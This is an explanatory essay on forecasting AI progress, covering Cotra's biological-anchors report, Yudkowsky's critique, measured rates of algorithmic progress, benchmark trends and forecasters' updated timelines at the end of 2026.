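A test result describes one model, but people who plan years ahead have to forecast what models that nobody has built will be able to do. A fixed-method forecast assumes that developers will keep using a known approach and estimates how far it can take them. One such forecast is that language models will stall once they run out of new text to learn from. A trend forecast extends a measured rate of improvement without specifying which methods will produce it. For example, Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, held for decades while chipmakers kept changing their manufacturing methods.

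Suppose the computing power available for training grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for the AI chips sold each quarter. After three years, developers have $2.5^3$, or about 16, times as much. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that better algorithms also make each operation about six times as useful every year. If both rates continue and the gains multiply, three years bring

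$$(2.5 \times 6)^3 = 3{,}375$$

times as much effective computing power. With methods fixed, developers would need nearly six more years of hardware growth to make up the difference.

The larger figure allows for new methods, but it is based on the assumption that people will keep finding them at about the same rate as before.

### From brains to dates

The best-known attempt to forecast AI this way is *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Transformative AI here means AI that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. Cotra asked when someone could afford to train it, and broke the question into four parts:

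1. How much computation would the training take with the methods of 2020?
2. How fast do better algorithms reduce that amount?
3. How fast does computation get cheaper?
4. How much will the biggest spender pay for one training run?

Nobody knew the answer to the first question, so Cotra compared AI with biology in several ways, which she called anchors. One anchor is the computation that a human brain does while growing up. This is about $10^{24}$ operations, assuming roughly $10^{15}$ per second for a billion seconds, or 32 years. OpenAI had used about a third as much to train its language model GPT-3. Another anchor is the computation done by every nervous system since animals first evolved. Cotra gave most of the weight to anchors based on training a neural network about as powerful as a brain.

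In round numbers, such a network does $10^{16}$ operations for each second of experience and needs $10^{13}$ training examples. If an example lasts $h$ seconds, training takes

$$10^{16} \times 10^{13} \times h = 10^{29}\,h$$

operations. The value of $h$ depends on how long the network must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. If half a minute is enough, training takes about $3 \times 10^{30}$ operations. If each example lasts a year, it takes a million times as many.

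Cotra gave the anchors a combined weight of 90 per cent and, as Epoch AI explains, left 10 per cent for the possibility that all of them were far too low. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her resulting forecast as a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

The report therefore holds methods fixed in its first step and adds a trend in its second. This trend is a single rate of algorithmic progress that stands for nearly everything researchers might invent after 2020. Cotra based it mainly on a study of image-recognition networks, which found that the computation needed to match a network called AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress, with a halving every two to three years, because researchers can work directly on a narrow test but could not yet work directly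 on transformative AI. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she says that of the four components she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress".

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, objected to the whole approach. He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on how much hardware people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the hardware but not the knowledge, and they have hardly any idea how much hardware that knowledge saves.

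His main example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that a brain does about $10^{13}$ operations per second. Moravec predicted that supercomputers would match this by 2010 and that human-level AI would arrive around then. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008 without producing human-level AI. Yudkowsky compared this reasoning to expecting AI once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because a brain runs on 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy so differently that the comparison is useless, and he thought the same was true of how they use computation.

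Yudkowsky also argued that this kind of estimate tends to be too high. Around 2006, someone had calculated that evolution used about $10^{43}$ operations to produce the human brain, and concluded that AI was far off. Yudkowsky thought the figure absurdly high at the time, though he couldn't have said which more efficient method researchers would find. Knowledge rarely disappears, so the computation needed by the most efficient known method usually falls over time. If AI arrived as late as 2040, he wrote, its makers would get there by "some route that you don't know how to take".

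He named mixture-of-experts, which uses only part of a network for each token, as a possible example, though he didn't expect it to succeed. Many leading models now use it. He was right that the methods would change and that he couldn't identify the change in advance.

Cotra's report did include algorithmic progress, so Yudkowsky checked its rate against past results. If the computation needed for a given result halves every two to three years, that seemed to imply that researchers with only the techniques of 2017 could have matched GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by using about twice as much computation. It also seemed to imply that the techniques of 2006 could have produced professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computation. He found both claims incredible. Later work supports his general point. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, replacing an older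 type of network with the transformer in 2017 and 2018 made a huge difference, and the difference grows with scale, so no fixed multiple of computation can describe the advantage of the new method over the old one.

### Bounding the date

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, answered that Yudkowsky had mistaken the report's purpose. Karnofsky saw its estimate as a soft upper bound on how long transformative AI would take, because if one route becomes affordable in a given year, someone will probably have built it by then, by that route or a cheaper one. According to the report, its model probably overestimated the chance of transformative AI in the very near term, when data or testing might cause delays, and underestimated it in the long term, when people would probably have found an entirely different path.

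This is a sound use of a known method, because the method's cost is an upper bound on the cost of the best one. Karnofsky could therefore agree, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the report. He also doubted that a wholly new approach would replace deep learning by 2040, since deep learning had produced most of AI's breakthroughs for nearly a decade.

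But the upper bound holds only if the known method works, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT trained with then-current techniques would stop improving "not very far beyond the GPT-3 level". He said it might behave as GPT-4 would, "but not much better".

That was a fixed-method forecast too, and developers never tested it in its exact form because they kept changing the techniques. The nearest evidence comes from figures that Anthropic published in December 2026, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises. They compare models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, and by a capability index:

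| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than GPT-4o and scores 10 points higher, so progress in pretraining had not stopped. But o1, which OpenAI trained to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning, gained more than 15 points over GPT-4o at about the same loss. Even if Yudkowsky was right about the 2021 recipe, his suspicion would have been wrong as a bound on AI systems.

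### Why the dates came out late

Cotra soon moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave a 15 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050. Her main reasons for the change were that AI might transform the world by automating AI research alone, that training on short tasks might be enough to automate that research, and that AI had improved surprisingly fast.

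The retrospective in Astral Codex Ten gives a different explanation for the late dates. It draws on a comparison by John Crox between the growth that forecasters had assumed and Epoch AI's later measurements. The bottom row of this table adds how long each total rate would take to produce a trillionfold increase, which is roughly the gap the report had to cross:

| | Assumed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
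| Yearly growth in training computation | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Yearly gain from algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Both together | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |
| Time for a trillionfold increase | 22 years | 12 years |

The report's median was later than 2042 partly because Cotra expected spending to grow more slowly after the first few years. Algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall, measured in powers of ten. Cotra's adjustment for harder tasks made the error worse, but even the unadjusted AlexNet rate would have given only a 1.7-fold gain per year. Later research found that progress looks much slower on easy tasks, where people have already made most of the improvements, than on frontier tasks.

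When Crox put the measured rates into an updated version of the economist Tom Davidson's model, it gave 2030 as the date for human-level AI. Astral Codex Ten counts this as a success because 2030 matches what many people now expect. The match is weak evidence, since their expectations could be wrong too. The retrospective also gives Yudkowsky partial credit. He had argued that AI would come sooner than the report's median date, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because researchers found something better. No new paradigm had replaced deep learning, but deep learning had succeeded quickly.

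The assumed rate of algorithmic progress still changes how close present models seem to the anchors. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. With six years of algorithmic progress, $10^{26}$ operations are equivalent to about $5 \times 10^{26}$ with 2020 methods at Cotra's assumed rate, $7 \times 10^{28}$ at a threefold yearly gain and $5 \times 10^{30}$ at a sixfold gain. The last figure is slightly above the $3 \times 10^{30}$ calculated earlier for training on half-minute tasks. At Cotra's rate, the models would still be short of the $3 \times 10^{30}$ figure by a factor of more than 6,000.

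### How fast do algorithms improve?

Estimates of algorithmic progress depend on what people count. Ho and colleagues found in a 2024 paper that the pretraining computation needed for a given level of ability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the rate at 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. This estimate includes improvements after pretraining and is based on the models that reached each existing level of ability with the least computation. Matching an existing model is probably easier than building the first one, so this rate is weaker evidence of progress at the frontier.

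The gains may also depend on how much computation a training run uses. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. In that example, mixture-of-experts improves efficiency only 1.1-fold in a training run of $10^{20}$ operations but fourfold in one of $10^{25}$. Part of the sixfold yearly gain may therefore occur only because developers have more hardware. If the hardware stopped growing, three years of algorithmic progress might improve efficiency by less than the factor of 216 in the opening calculation.

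Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities, though he called computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need computation to find out which of their ideas work.

A measure can hold methods fixed without anyone intending it to, as in a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He suggested that AI companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), replying in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the capability index, according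 to oaoage. A limit on loss alone could also lead companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks might be more dangerous.

### A trend that changed slope

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one scale and measures results regardless of method. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen steadily by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Models without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year.

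The steady trend held for about two years. Extending it from the early reasoning models gives a best score of 167 to 169 for November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had already reached 169, and on 9 November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, roughly four to six months ahead of the trend. Extending the pre-2024 rate of 6 points a year would have given about 150. That older trend failed badly when developers adopted a new training method.

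Researchers disagree about whether AI's contribution to research is speeding up the trend again. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that METR attributed 80 per cent of the past year's acceleration to AI.

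Tadepalli thinks the true share is below half, because a company whose researchers get more done has good reason to buy them more computation for experiments. He uses a model in which

$$\text{progress} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{computation})^{0.45}.$$

If AI makes a company's researchers four times as productive, progress speeds up only 2.1-fold. If the company also quadruples its computation, progress speeds up fourfold.

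In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist proposed a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025, but the frontier did not accelerate twice. Anthropic may just have got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning later, in which case its acceleration is not a sign that AI has started to speed up AI research.

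### Forecasts against outcomes

The best recent forecast to score is Cotra's, made on 14 January 2026, of METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes about half the time. The best model measured by then had a time horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend, a little less than two doublings a year, implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra allowed for faster progress and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance each of less than about 15 hours and more than about 40.

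In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The range was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. But the model had solved 14 of those at least some of the time. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote that 24 hours no longer seemed plausible for the end of the year and guessed more than 100. Her earlier forecast had extended a trend that didn't hold methods fixed, and she had raised the result, but it still looked too low within weeks.

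Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, made a similar mistake. He had expected AI progress to be slightly slower in 2026 than in 2025, but in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* he wrote that he now expected it to be a good deal faster.

Other forecasts have overestimated the pace of AI progress. In 1999 Yudkowsky, then a teenager, gave 2020 as his most realistic estimate for an AI that improves itself to far beyond human level, and expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. In 2025 Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI", with abilities like those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, would arrive by early 2027. Greenblatt gave this about a 6 per cent chance in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. With that date now only weeks away, the prediction looks right about mathematics, where AI systems have settled famous conjectures,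 but too early about most other work. AI systems still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for employees on its own research tasks.

AI scores have risen on benchmarks of both mathematics and freelance work, but they have risen further in mathematics. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, the best score was about 5 per cent in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version in September 2026. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index was introduced, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent in November 2026.

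These gains are hard to compare as percentages, because a score can't rise above 100. The ratio of successes to failures is a better measure. It rose about 770-fold on Tier 4 in 14 months and about 27-fold on the Remote Labor Index in 13 months. A forecaster who treated the first scores as limits would have been badly wrong about both tests. It would also have been wrong to expect freelance work to keep pace with mathematics, because GPT-6 Astra had a near-perfect score on Tier 4 but completed only about 21 per cent of the freelance projects to a professional standard.

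### Many small innovations, or a new kind of optimiser

These results bear on a 2008 argument between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson held that technology improves mainly through many small innovations, spread over many people and organisations. On this view, any single insight is a small part of the total and does not disrupt the trend. Hanson accepted that growth rates can jump. By his estimates, the world economy doubled about every thousand years under farming and about every 15 years under industry, and he thought AI could bring another jump. But he thought such jumps were rare, and that one project was unlikely to find a few insights powerful enough to leave the rest of the world behind.

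Yudkowsky replied that the trends depend on who or what is doing the inventing. He argued that human brains produced Moore's law, so we shouldn't expect the same trend once minds that think thousands of times faster design the chips. He had made this argument to the futurist Ray Kurzweil at a talk in about 2004, and Kurzweil answered that faster research by AI was what would keep Moore's law on track. Both expected AI to speed up research, but they disagreed about whether the research problems would get harder at the same rate as the researchers improved.

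AI progress since 2012 has mostly fit Hanson's view. Transformers, better use of training data and mixture-of-experts all arrived without causing a sharp jump in general measures of progress, and even reasoning models only about doubled the slope of Epoch AI's index. But Hanson also expected AI to need a great deal of separate work for each field, and general-purpose language models are strong evidence against that. Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that AlphaGo and GPT-3 had surprised him too, because he had argued for a minimum level of generality and partly forgotten that it was a minimum.

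Matrix multiplication supports Yudkowsky's view much better. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's model lowered the exponent by an amount that would have taken about a thousand years at the average pace from 1990 to August 2026. An AI system had become the optimiser, and the earlier trend in that problem was useless as a guide. But such a result barely changes an index averaged over dozens of tests. A trend forecast is therefore safer for AI as a whole than for any one problem, particularly one where a machine can check the answers.

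### Timelines at the end of 2026

Most forecasters who have published updates this year now predict earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder if it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics. His forecast assumes that AI research will resemble mathematics. Parts of it do, since a computer can measure whether a program runs faster,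 but choosing which expensive experiment to run is closer to the open-ended work on which AI has improved more slowly.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who debated the question on Patel's podcast two weeks later, expects a longer wait. He gave about a 20 per cent chance that AI would rapidly improve itself beyond every human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation. The two forecasts are closer than the dates suggest, because full automation requires AI systems to do all the work people do, including physical work, which is harder than matching the best experts.

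Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan dispute how much we could learn about AI's effects from such dates. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organisations will determine how fast AI changes the world. A hospital has to retrain its staff, decide who is liable for mistakes and satisfy regulators, however good the model is. They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which fits the results on FrontierMath and the Remote Labor Index.

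Their argument matters for Cotra's original question because she defined transformative AI by economic growth. A model could have all the necessary abilities years before the economy grew ten times as fast. But the argument is based on how long institutions took to adopt earlier technologies, and some users of AI face few of those delays. For example, an AI company can use a new model in its own research on the day training ends.
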